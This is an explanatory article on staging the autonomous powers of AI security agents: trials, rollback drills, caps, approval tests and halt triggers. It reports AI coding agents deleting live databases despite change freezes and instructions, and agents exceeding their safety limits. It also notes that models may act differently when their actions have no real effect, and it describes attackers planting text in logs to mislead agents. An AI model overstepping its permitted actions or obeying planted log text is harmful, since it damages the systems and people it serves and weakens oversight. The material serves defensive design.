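At 14:05 an agent finds signs of an intruder on a standby database server and proposes isolating it. At 14:10 the main database fails and the standby takes over. If an analyst approves the isolation at 14:12, the company loses both databases, yet a reviewer who reads the evidence from 14:05 will still call the proposal correct. When an agent acts without approval, there is less time for the situation to change, but it still can. In the invented company's sample record, 73 seconds pass between the alert and the proposal.

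In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) adapt rules for self-driving cars to automated cyber defence. In one hypothetical case, an agent mistakes an approved migration for ransomware, and its response takes a customer service offline. They would have the agent go back to proposing actions instead of taking them whenever information about planned changes is missing or out of date.

The company can measure part of this gap during the trial. Software with read access can look up each target's role, address and user when the action would have run, and again when an analyst would have approved it. The number of targets that changed in between shows how often an action would have hit something different from what the agent had investigated. On a copy of the two databases, testers can switch the roles just after the agent proposes an action and check that the software does not carry it out.

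### Actions that stop halfway

A proposed response often has several steps. For a stolen password, the agent might disable the account, end its open sessions and isolate the employee's laptop. If the agent disables the account but times out when ending the sessions, the thief may still be using an open session while the employee can't log in to report anything odd. A detection-only record lists the three planned steps but doesn't show which would have failed.

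Testers can interrupt the response after each step on a copy of the environment to see whether the agent retries, undoes the first step, tells a person or reports success. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a control system for cloud-engineering agents in which every test run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure, after a limited number of retries. Remediation needs the same standard, because analysts will stop watching the laptop if they believe it has been isolated.

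Rollback can fail as well. On 21 April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook svchost.exe, a Windows component that runs background services, for a virus. Computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3 lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, relayed reports of networks with thousands of machines down and of organisations that had to close until their computers were fixed. Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs* gave early estimates of 30,000 to 60,000 affected machines. In its first statement, which Krebs on Security (2010) published, McAfee referred to "moderate to significant performance issues".

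McAfee's central management tool had helped spread the update, but it couldn't undo the damage because the broken computers were off the network. Some administrators found ways to repair machines remotely if svchost.exe was still in place. Others had to visit each computer, and a reader of Bruneau's post expected to walk to 1,000 of them with a USB stick. McAfee said the update had passed its quality testing, according to eWeek.

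A rollback command therefore mustn't depend on anything the action cuts off. Security products usually keep an isolated laptop connected to their own management service for this reason, but an agent that changes a firewall could cut that connection too. In a rollback drill, staff carry out the action on a spare machine, reverse it, and time how long the machine takes to work normally again. Kang and colleagues would suspend an agent's authority if a drill failed or took too long. One successful drill is weak evidence, and even 20 in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 14%.

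### How each action changes the evidence

When an agent isolates a file server, the laptops that use it keep trying to reconnect. Dozens of computers making failed connections can look like a worm looking for machines to infect, so the agent might isolate the laptops next. In detection-only mode the file server stays online, so the agent never receives the alerts that isolating it would have caused.

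A little arithmetic shows how fast such errors can grow. If each isolation leads on average to r further isolations, one isolation produces a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r),

as long as r is below 1. The invented company's agent proposed 244 isolations in March. With r at 0.2, carrying them out would have led to 305, and with r at 0.9 to 2,440. If r is 1 or more, the chain can continue until the agent runs out of targets or someone stops it. In a detection-only trial r is always zero, however badly the agent would react to its own effects.

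A simulator can include those effects. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) simulates a company network in which five agents defend against an intruder over 500 steps. The agents learned by trial and error and weren't language models. They could restore a computer, which removes the intruder but takes the computer offline during the rebuild. Silva allowed 50 restores per run. Every method that learned only from a security score exceeded this limit in every run, with averages of 311 to 430 restores.

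One of these methods averaged 355 restores. When Silva included disruption in its training, the average fell to 15.5, and only 0.3% of runs broke the limit. Restores are a rough proxy for downtime, and a simulated network can't show how often a real agent would overreact. Still, the results show that agents can learn to defend a network in ways companies wouldn't tolerate when their training score doesn't count disruption.

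Models may also behave differently when they can tell that their actions have no effect, so a company can't assume that an agent will be equally cautious once its actions are real.

### Many sound actions at once

A web shop runs on six servers and needs four of them at busy times. An agent correctly finds intruders on three. Isolating two of those servers costs no sales, but isolating all three takes the shop offline. Reviewers who judge each proposed isolation separately could approve all three. The break-even formula would not reveal the problem either, because it uses the same average cost for every isolation.

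In November 2026, outages hit several US banks, a National Security Agency (NSA) network and other large organisations. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report based on three unnamed sources. The sources said bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed patches for flaws found by AI had temporarily overwhelmed their systems. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rated the claim misleading because public explanations from JPMorgan, the NSA and the aviation regulator contradicted it.

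Six days later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly blamed real-time AI security patching for the recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Patching is therefore a well-supported explanation for one bank and a disputed one for the other organisations. Forlini describes IT staff struggling with the number of fixes, so these weren't cases of agents patching on their own. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

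Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. If each fix had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something at a given company, installing 170 would have a 16% chance of causing at least one breakage, and installing 1,400 would have a 75% chance. Most companies need only some of the fixes, but their risk grows in the same way. An agent that applied the fixes faster would also leave less time to notice a breakage before the next change.

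A single command can do as much damage as a thousand small ones. In another hypothetical case from Kang and colleagues, maintenance puts a system's clocks out of sync, so employees' time-based login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for a password attack and revokes the whole organisation's credentials.

The invented company can use the trial's log to estimate some of the effects of isolating many machines. It can place all 244 proposed isolations on a timeline, assume each would have lasted four hours, and count how many servers from the same group would have been offline together. It can also estimate the workload for the people who reconnect machines. If one faulty software update led the agent to isolate 50 laptops in an afternoon, and each took 20 minutes to check and reconnect, the help desk would have almost 17 hours of work.

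### Attackers who use the agent

While an agent only reports, attackers gain little by making it flag a healthy server, though they might waste an analyst's time or distract the security team. Once the agent can isolate servers, the same trick can take the payment system offline. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) lists this among the goals of an attacker who controls the text in a log, and warns that a wrong action in an industrial plant can also endanger safety.

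Attackers can put text in logs because logs record what visitors send. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) gives the example of the user-agent string, which is meant to identify the visitor's browser but can contain any text an attacker chooses. It recommends separating such fields from those the cloud provider fills in, and marking them as data before the model reads them. This helps, but the agent still has to read some of what attackers write.

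*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which crafted requests planted misleading data in monitoring records, leading IT-operations agents to compromise the groups of servers they managed. Cleaning the records first blocked these attacks without hurting the agents' normal performance. A detection-only month without such attacks can't show that an agent would resist them, because attackers had little reason to target an agent that couldn't act.

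Some attackers can use the agent's actions to cause harm without deceiving it. If a system locks accounts after several wrong passwords, anyone can lock out an employee by typing wrong passwords. Similarly, an intruder who wants a server offline can launch an obvious attack on it and let the agent isolate it. A detection-only trial would count the agent's verdict in its favour because the verdict would be correct.

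Attackers also adapt to a response they can observe. If renaming many files gets a computer isolated within two minutes, they can rename files more slowly or start on many computers at once. Silva tested this by training a simulated attacker against defenders that had stopped learning. In the worst case, the defenders that had learned to limit disruption lost less performance than those trained on the security score alone. To test a real agent, the company needs a red team that knows the agent's rules and tries both to get past the agent and to make it isolate a healthy machine. The team should work on a copy, where a successful attack does no harm.

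### Faulty updates after a good trial

McAfee's customers would probably have avoided the worst of the 2010 incident if their software had only reported the supposed virus. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) says the failure appeared when the software tried to clean the flagged file.

A later incident at Microsoft allows a direct comparison of reporting and acting. On 13 January 2023, faulty updates made one of Defender's attack surface reduction rules match harmless files, and Defender deleted them. Most were shortcuts, the icons people click to start programs. In Microsoft's post *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, Woodgate (2023) wrote that only customers with the rule in block mode were affected. The post doesn't give the total number of computers affected.

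On a computer in Audit mode that day, Defender could log the false matches without deleting the shortcuts. Administrators could have seen that the rule was misfiring, but they might not have guessed that Defender would delete files, since the rule's name mentions only blocking calls from Office macros. The corrected update stopped the deletions but didn't restore the shortcuts, so Microsoft wrote a recovery script, which had reached version 5.0 by 23 January. AppRiver (2023) lists the incident as lasting almost six days.

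A month of clean audit results in December wouldn't have prevented any of this, because the fault arrived with an update in January. The same can happen with an AI agent, because a vendor can replace the model after the trial. A company can keep a second copy of the agent in detection-only mode and give it every update first. One of Bruneau's readers did something similar with McAfee's updates, sending them to a group of evaluation computers before the rest.

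A faulty content update, not a detection error, caused the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. The update went to CrowdStrike's sensor, a program that watches for attacks on each computer. According to The Hacker News (2024), the company's validation step worked with 21 inputs, but the part of the sensor that reads the content received only 20. The sensor tried to read memory past the end of its data, and Windows crashed. The outage affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, and disrupted hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

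Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was live for 78 minutes and that CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March. Withdrawing the update didn't fix computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

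Detection-only mode would not have helped here, because the sensor crashed Windows without trying to block anything. An agent that reads existing logs through a read-only account adds little risk of this kind. An agent that installs its own sensor on every computer can crash them all during the trial, so the company should install and update the sensor on a few computers first.

### AI agents that damaged live systems

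The best-known cases of AI agents damaging live systems involve not security agents but other kinds, mostly agents that write software. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a programming tools company, deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes.

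A coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a startup that runs reservations and payments for car-rental businesses, in nine seconds. Chandler (2026) writes in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent was instructed not to run destructive commands unless asked. The deletion also removed all the backups and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

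An ordinary restore drill at PocketOS could have succeeded the day before the deletion, because the backups still existed. In a more useful drill, staff assume that the agent has deleted everything it could reach with its own credentials and any others it might find, then rebuild the system from what remains.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar loss in October 2026, when an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage, and its count can't be converted to a failure rate without knowing how many agents worked safely. The cases do show that these accidents are no longer isolated.

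### Comparing the tests

Replaying old cases is the easiest test to run, but it can't test an agent beyond its first action. If the agent isolates a server at 10:14 in a replay, the logs after 10:14 still record what happened with the server connected, so they don't show the effects of isolating it.

Testers can see how a system reacts to an agent's actions by running the agent on a working copy. AIOpsLab, a test environment for IT-operations agents, sets up small cloud applications, introduces faults, and gives the agent monitoring data and a command line. It then scores how well the agent detects, locates, explains and repairs each fault. A company can use the same method on a copy of its own systems. Dividing the agent's work into logged stages also helps, because testers can find the stage that failed, correct it and rerun the work from there.

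Copies leave out whatever nobody knew about, such as the barcode scanners that depended on the invoice server. Planted test machines are real computers on the live network that nobody needs. The invented company could set up three laptops and a server, with scripts that log in and open files like employees. It would run a second instance of the agent under its own account, with permission to isolate only those four machines. Testers would then stage an attack on one of them and check whether the agent isolates the right machine and how long that takes. They should also confirm that the system blocks the agent's request to isolate any other computer.

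| Test | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Replay of old cases** | Whether a new model or instruction changes the agent's verdicts | Everything that follows the first action |
| **Copy of the environment** | Interrupted actions, chains of errors, attempts to provoke the agent | Unknown dependencies and the behaviour of real users |
| **Planted test machines** | Whether the real command, permissions and network connection work | Harm to the people and services that rely on a real target |
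| **Planned disconnection by an engineer** | Which services fail when a real server goes offline | How the agent would behave, and jobs that run rarely |
| **Rollback drill** | Whether staff can restore a machine, and how fast | Whether the agent should have acted at all |

For laptops, the company needs little more than the test machines, some drills and the timeline of proposed isolations, because wrongly isolating a laptop does so little harm. Servers would need every test in the table, but the company can postpone that work until an agent comes close to the pass mark for servers.

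## Granting remediation actions in steps

At the meeting on 13 April, the invented company applies the pass marks it wrote down before the trial. The agent's overall precision of 18.4% (about 14% to 24%) is above the 3.8% mark for laptops but below the 80% mark for servers. The company can therefore start letting the agent isolate laptops, but keeps it in detection-only mode for servers. The separate precision figures for laptops and servers lead to the same decision.

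At the company's assumed costs, isolating all 204 laptops that the agent proposed in March would have saved $180,000 (36 real attacks at $5,000 each) and wasted $33,600 (168 healthy machines at $200 each). Isolating the 40 servers would have saved $45,000 and wasted $620,000.

### Capping the number of actions

A pass mark limits the share of wrong actions but not their number. The agent proposed 199 wrong isolations in 30 days, nearly seven a day. Excluding servers reduces the total to 168. At that rate, if the company has 2,000 laptops, each would be wrongly isolated about once a year on average, which employees may not tolerate even if each isolation costs only $200.

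A stricter confidence cut-off would reduce the number of wrong isolations. Suppose it prevented 120 wrong isolations a month but also 6 right ones. The company would save $24,000 on interruptions and lose $30,000 by acting late on attacks. It might accept the net loss of $6,000 a month to avoid 120 complaints, but it would first have to test the new cut-off on new alerts.

Bursts of isolations need a separate daily limit. The agent proposes 6.8 laptop isolations a day on average. If they were independent, it would propose more than 15 in a day only about once in 550 days, so a cap of 15 would rarely be reached. If a faulty software update made 50 healthy laptops look infected in one afternoon, the cap would stop the agent from isolating more than 15 of them. Without a cap, a worse fault of the same kind could disconnect all 2,000 laptops.

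The agent would also reach the cap when responding to a real worm. Stopping at 15 laptops saves $7,000 if the other 35 are healthy, but could cost $175,000 if they are infected. The system should page a person as soon as the agent reaches the cap, and that person needs the power to raise it.

The automation platform has to enforce the cap, because an agent that has learned to respect a limit may still exceed it. In the simulated network described earlier, one of Silva's trained defenders averaged 48.2 restores per run, just under the limit of 50, but exceeded it in 13.8% of runs. Silva also set separate limits for responses without visible evidence of an attack (10) and changes to network traffic (20). The invented company will also need separate limits if it grants the agent a second kind of action.

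### Steps and the evidence for each

The company grants the power to isolate laptops in three steps and lists the actions that will always need approval:

| Step | What the agent may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval for every action** | Isolate an office laptop after an analyst approves | Precision above 3.8%, a successful isolation of a spare laptop, and refusal of every other action |
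| **Small group** | Isolate any of 200 laptops without approval, for up to four hours | Two weeks of approved isolations that hit the right laptop and ended on request |
| **Wider scope** | Isolate any office laptop without approval, up to 15 a day | A measured cost per wrong isolation that keeps precision above the break-even level, and no chains of further isolations |
| **Permanent approval** | Propose deleting data, revoking many accounts at once or changing a firewall for a whole site | Tests for each action before the agent may carry it out, even with approval |

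The approval step should be short. Two weeks would produce about 95 laptop proposals, of which about 17 should be right, enough to reveal most faults in the command or the permissions. Each extra month of approvals could cost up to $146,400, the net benefit of acting immediately on the March proposals.

The small group provides the company's first direct evidence about C, the cost of isolating a healthy computer. Two hundred laptops should produce about 20 isolations a month, 17 of them wrong. Staff can record how long each employee was offline and what work they lost. The company should pick the laptops at random rather than ask for volunteers, who might include IT staff. IT staff would notice an isolation quickly and know whom to call, so their losses would be unusually small.

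A time limit keeps a device isolated by mistake from staying cut off all weekend. Microsoft has built one into a preview feature of Defender for Endpoint aimed at employees' workstations, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. Isolation ends automatically after a set period, and security staff can end it sooner. An infected laptop also reconnects when the period ends, even if nobody has examined it, so the company should page an analyst before then.

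Permanently requiring approval may also make sense for red agents that exploit flaws. Spcnet.it reports that Microsoft's Web App Pen Test Agent stayed within its safety limits in 91% of constrained tests. An agent that crosses its limits in 9% of tests needs a technical barrier as well as an approver.

### SecODD's permitted combinations

Permission to isolate laptops would still cover the finance director's laptop on the last day of the quarter. SecODD, which Kang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, is a way to write narrower permissions. It borrows the operational design domain from self-driving cars, where a manufacturer might declare that a car can drive itself only on motorways in dry weather.

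For a security agent, the domain is a set of permitted combinations:

ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P.

A is the set of asset types, T the types of time period, D the levels of data sensitivity and P the possible actions. The symbol ⊆ means that the organisation permits only some of the combinations. Four asset types, three types of period, three sensitivity levels and five actions give 180 combinations, and the invented company might begin by permitting two or three. It could let the agent isolate an ordinary office laptop on any day, but not a finance laptop at quarter-end.

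Kang and colleagues give an example in which an agent may isolate computers outside production but needs two people's approval to act on customer-facing services. The agent may not revoke credentials across the whole organisation, and it takes no automatic containment actions during migrations and maintenance.

SecODD also defines four control states:

| State | What happens |
|---|---|
| **Advisory** | The agent proposes and a person decides |
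| **Reversible automated** | The agent acts, and staff can undo the action within a set time |
| **High-impact automated** | The agent takes a serious action that somebody authorised in advance, and people must review it afterwards |
| **Halt** | The agent stops and keeps only minimal powers |

SecODD's advisory state covers both detection-only mode and approval mode, since its example is a prepared response waiting for an analyst's sign-off. A company that adopts SecODD should keep the two modes separate, because in approval mode a careless click can trigger an isolation.

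In one of the paper's two scenarios, an agent mistakes an approved migration for ransomware. It detects mass renaming on an important application server, cuts the server off from the network, ends the open sessions and freezes the account the application runs under, so customers lose the service.

Kang and colleagues then audit the response. It passes three of the four checks because the records are complete, a person could have intervened in time, and rollback works. It fails the other because the permitted combinations did not account for the migration. They would return the agent to the advisory state when information about planned changes is missing, require two independent signs of ransomware before any containment, and suspend the agent's automatic powers after repeated false positives on the same kind of critical asset.

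Kang and colleagues evaluated their rules by applying them to two invented scenarios, and they state that the pass and fail marks aren't measurements from a working security team. The exercise shows that people can use the rules to work out what went wrong, but not that the rules would prevent wrong isolations.

SecODD lets an organisation widen the domain temporarily, for example to isolate a production server when there are severe signs of ransomware and a recent check has confirmed that the system can be trusted. A large migration also looks like severe ransomware, so this exception might allow the agent to isolate a production server during a migration, as in the scenario. The invented company should leave the exception out.

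### What approval can and can't catch

Kang and colleagues argue that a dashboard counts as oversight only if a qualified person can understand an agent's action and override it in time. Both conditions are hard to meet.

The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on understanding. Analysts in Bono's phishing trial were much better at catching wrong flags than wrong clearances, which is mildly reassuring because a proposed isolation is a kind of flag. The pathology experiment is less reassuring, because bad advice sometimes led people to change right answers. Neither experiment tested people who had been approving proposals for months, or who had 50 of them waiting. At ten minutes each, 50 proposals take more than eight hours, so analysts would have to rush them or leave some laptops connected until the next day.

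A high approval rate does not prove that an agent's proposals are accurate. Suppose the company's analysts had approved 95% of the 204 laptop proposals in March. Only 36 proposals were right, so at least 158 of the 194 approved isolations would have been wrong. Analysts might approve that many because they are tired and don't read the proposals, or because a wrong isolation costs $200 and a late one costs $5,000. The company therefore still needs adjudication to measure accuracy.

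With an agent this imprecise, fatigue could also lead analysts to reject proposals by default. An analyst who rejected every laptop proposal would be right 82% of the time but would stop no attacks.

The company can test whether analysts read the proposals by planting wrong ones. A planted proposal might cite log entries from a different laptop, or name a machine that the change calendar lists as being rebuilt that morning. The platform must recognise planted proposals and refuse to carry them out even if an analyst approves them. If the company plants 20 and the analysts reject 16, the rejection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%.

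An analyst who rejects everything would get a perfect score on this test, so the queue should also include proposals that deserve approval, which the company can generate by staging attacks on spare laptops. The company should tell analysts that tests occur but not which proposals are tests. UNU advises buyers of Perception to try its approval process in realistic incidents, and the company will learn more from planted proposals if some arrive during a busy exercise.

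Response time is easier to measure. Kang and colleagues define the probability of intervention as the chance that a qualified person can override the agent within a set time limit, given the agent's control state and the time. The company can estimate this by paging the analyst on duty at random moments. It may find that somebody answers 95% of pages within five minutes during the day but only 60% at night.

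The product must also allow the override. UNU writes that users of Perception can stop a session, but Microsoft says nobody can stop or pause its identity-risk agent once a run starts. A run takes 10 to 15 minutes for 100 users. Being unable to stop it does little harm now, because the agent only makes suggestions and an administrator has to approve them. If the agent could disable accounts, it might disable 100 before anyone could intervene.

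SecODD's example permits automatic action during supervised operation and approved periods with few changes. For laptops, though, the best time to act without approval may be when no analyst is watching. Suppose a wrong isolation at 3 a.m. costs $50, because the laptop's user is asleep, and acting immediately on a real attack saves $20,000, because no analyst would look until morning. The break-even precision is then 50 / 20,050, or about 0.25%. This argument doesn't apply to servers, which often run backups and payroll at night, when nobody is available to reconnect them.

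### How Microsoft and Google have staged release

Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026), which announced Perception in July, described green agents as taking corrective actions. Montenegro reported the next day that Microsoft was withholding autonomous remediation from the preview, which began on 3 August. Reversible actions such as isolating a machine were due later in 2026, and riskier ones such as patching would still need human approval. Google's CodeMender, which rewrites vulnerable code, similarly hands each validated patch to a developer before deployment. Montenegro thinks this caution is right, because proposing a fix is easier than earning enough trust to apply it.

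Microsoft has kept to the cautious part of that plan. Perception's Risk Reduction Agent, which coordinates patching, was still in preview in November, and Spcnet.it reports that the IT team keeps final control of deployment. Microsoft's code scanner, MDASH, can propose fixes as pull requests, which developers can review before accepting.

It is less clear whether Perception now isolates machines by itself. In Microsoft's November announcement, the Attack Investigation Agent only recommends isolation, but according to the product page, agents can act on what they find, for example by containing a threat. Microsoft promises on that page that critical actions will require approval, but doesn't specify whether isolating a laptop is one. A customer can find out by staging an attack on a spare laptop and checking whether Perception waits for approval before isolating it.

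The product page also advises customers to start with low-risk uses and expand automation "as confidence grows". Confidence can grow simply because nothing has gone visibly wrong, so the invented company requires new measurements for each step. It also repeats the refusal test after every major release, because a vendor's update could add an automatic action that the company has not yet allowed.

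### Government guidance

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, its approach is to deploy agents progressively, starting with lower-risk tasks. In a passage quoted by the AI company TinyFish, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and evaluation methods mature.

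According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), agents can automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. Isolating a laptop is repetitive and fairly low-risk, but deciding when to do it isn't well defined, which is why the company needed a trial. In August, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for agents (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The NCSC adds in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if their agent crashes a server, while a defender has to keep that server running.

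Newer guidance puts more weight on speed. On 30 November, CISA issued an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, which attackers use to run intrusions with AI agents. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, Zurier (2026) reported CISA's statement that these tools increase the speed and scale of attacks but don't change the techniques or the flaws that attackers exploit. In *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, Eddy (2026) reported the alert as a call to contain intrusions faster.

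A company can contain attacks faster and still prefer reversible actions if the fast actions are easy to undo, such as isolating a laptop for four hours. The alert is a weaker argument for isolating servers automatically. With 22.5% precision and a cost of $20,000 per wrong isolation, the invented company would break even only if acting immediately saved about $69,000 per real attack, almost 14 times its estimate. If it thinks attacks have become that much faster, it can use a higher estimate in its next trial plan.

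### Taking powers back

In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, from preparation to recovery and reporting, according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. An agent doesn't have to go rogue to lose its powers, however. It may just have become less accurate, or the company may have changed around it. The invented company writes its triggers down before the first automatic isolation:

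| Trigger | Response | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent isolates anything except a permitted laptop | Halt | Any analyst on duty |
| A wrongly isolated laptop is offline for more than an hour | Approval for every action until a drill succeeds | The shift leader |
| The change calendar is missing or out of date | Approval for every action until it returns | The automation platform |
| Forty isolations in a row prove wrong | Detection-only mode | The automation platform, using the reviewers' verdicts |
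| The model, instructions or tools change, or the company's systems change substantially | Detection-only mode until the agent passes a new test | The automation platform or the system's owner |

The trigger is set at 40 wrong isolations in a row because most of this agent's isolations are wrong even when it is working as expected. At its March precision, a run of 20 would occur in about half of all months, so a trigger of 20 would keep removing an agent that hadn't changed. A run of 40 would occur in about one month in 80. It takes about six days to build up, which is acceptable for laptops but far too slow for servers.

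Any analyst can halt the agent, but only the head of IT operations can restore its powers, and only with new evidence. Analysts don't need a manager's approval to halt it because finding a manager may take an hour, during which the agent could disconnect more machines. An unnecessary halt costs the company about $5,000 a day in lost benefit. Kang and colleagues want at least two independent ways to halt an agent. The company could use a switch on the automation platform and a separate control that disables the agent's account. Montenegro argues in a later piece that a kill switch acts late and stops the whole agent, so it can't replace limits on what the agent may do.

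Halting the agent can leave laptops isolated, because the agent can no longer release them if the company disables the account it used to isolate them. Analysts should first block new isolations and cancel any queued commands. They should then review the open isolations one by one, because releasing them all at once would also reconnect the infected machines. Afterwards, the company repeats the refusal test, since a switch marked "off" may not have taken effect on the agent.

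The hour in the table starts when the laptop is isolated and ends when the employee can work again. Kang and colleagues measure recovery from the start of the rollback, which leaves out the time before anyone notices the mistake. If an employee takes 40 minutes to call the help desk, an analyst spends 15 minutes checking the laptop and the release takes 5, their recovery time is 5 minutes, even though the employee has lost an hour.

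Retesting the agent for laptops can be quick because the pass mark is low. A week should bring about 48 proposals, and five correct ones would put the lower end of the interval above 3.8%. The week would cost about $34,000 in lost benefit. If the vendor lets customers keep the old model for a while, the company can avoid most of that cost by using the old version for isolations while the new one processes the same alerts in detection-only mode. If the vendor changes models every month without offering that choice, the agent will spend about a quarter of its time in retesting.
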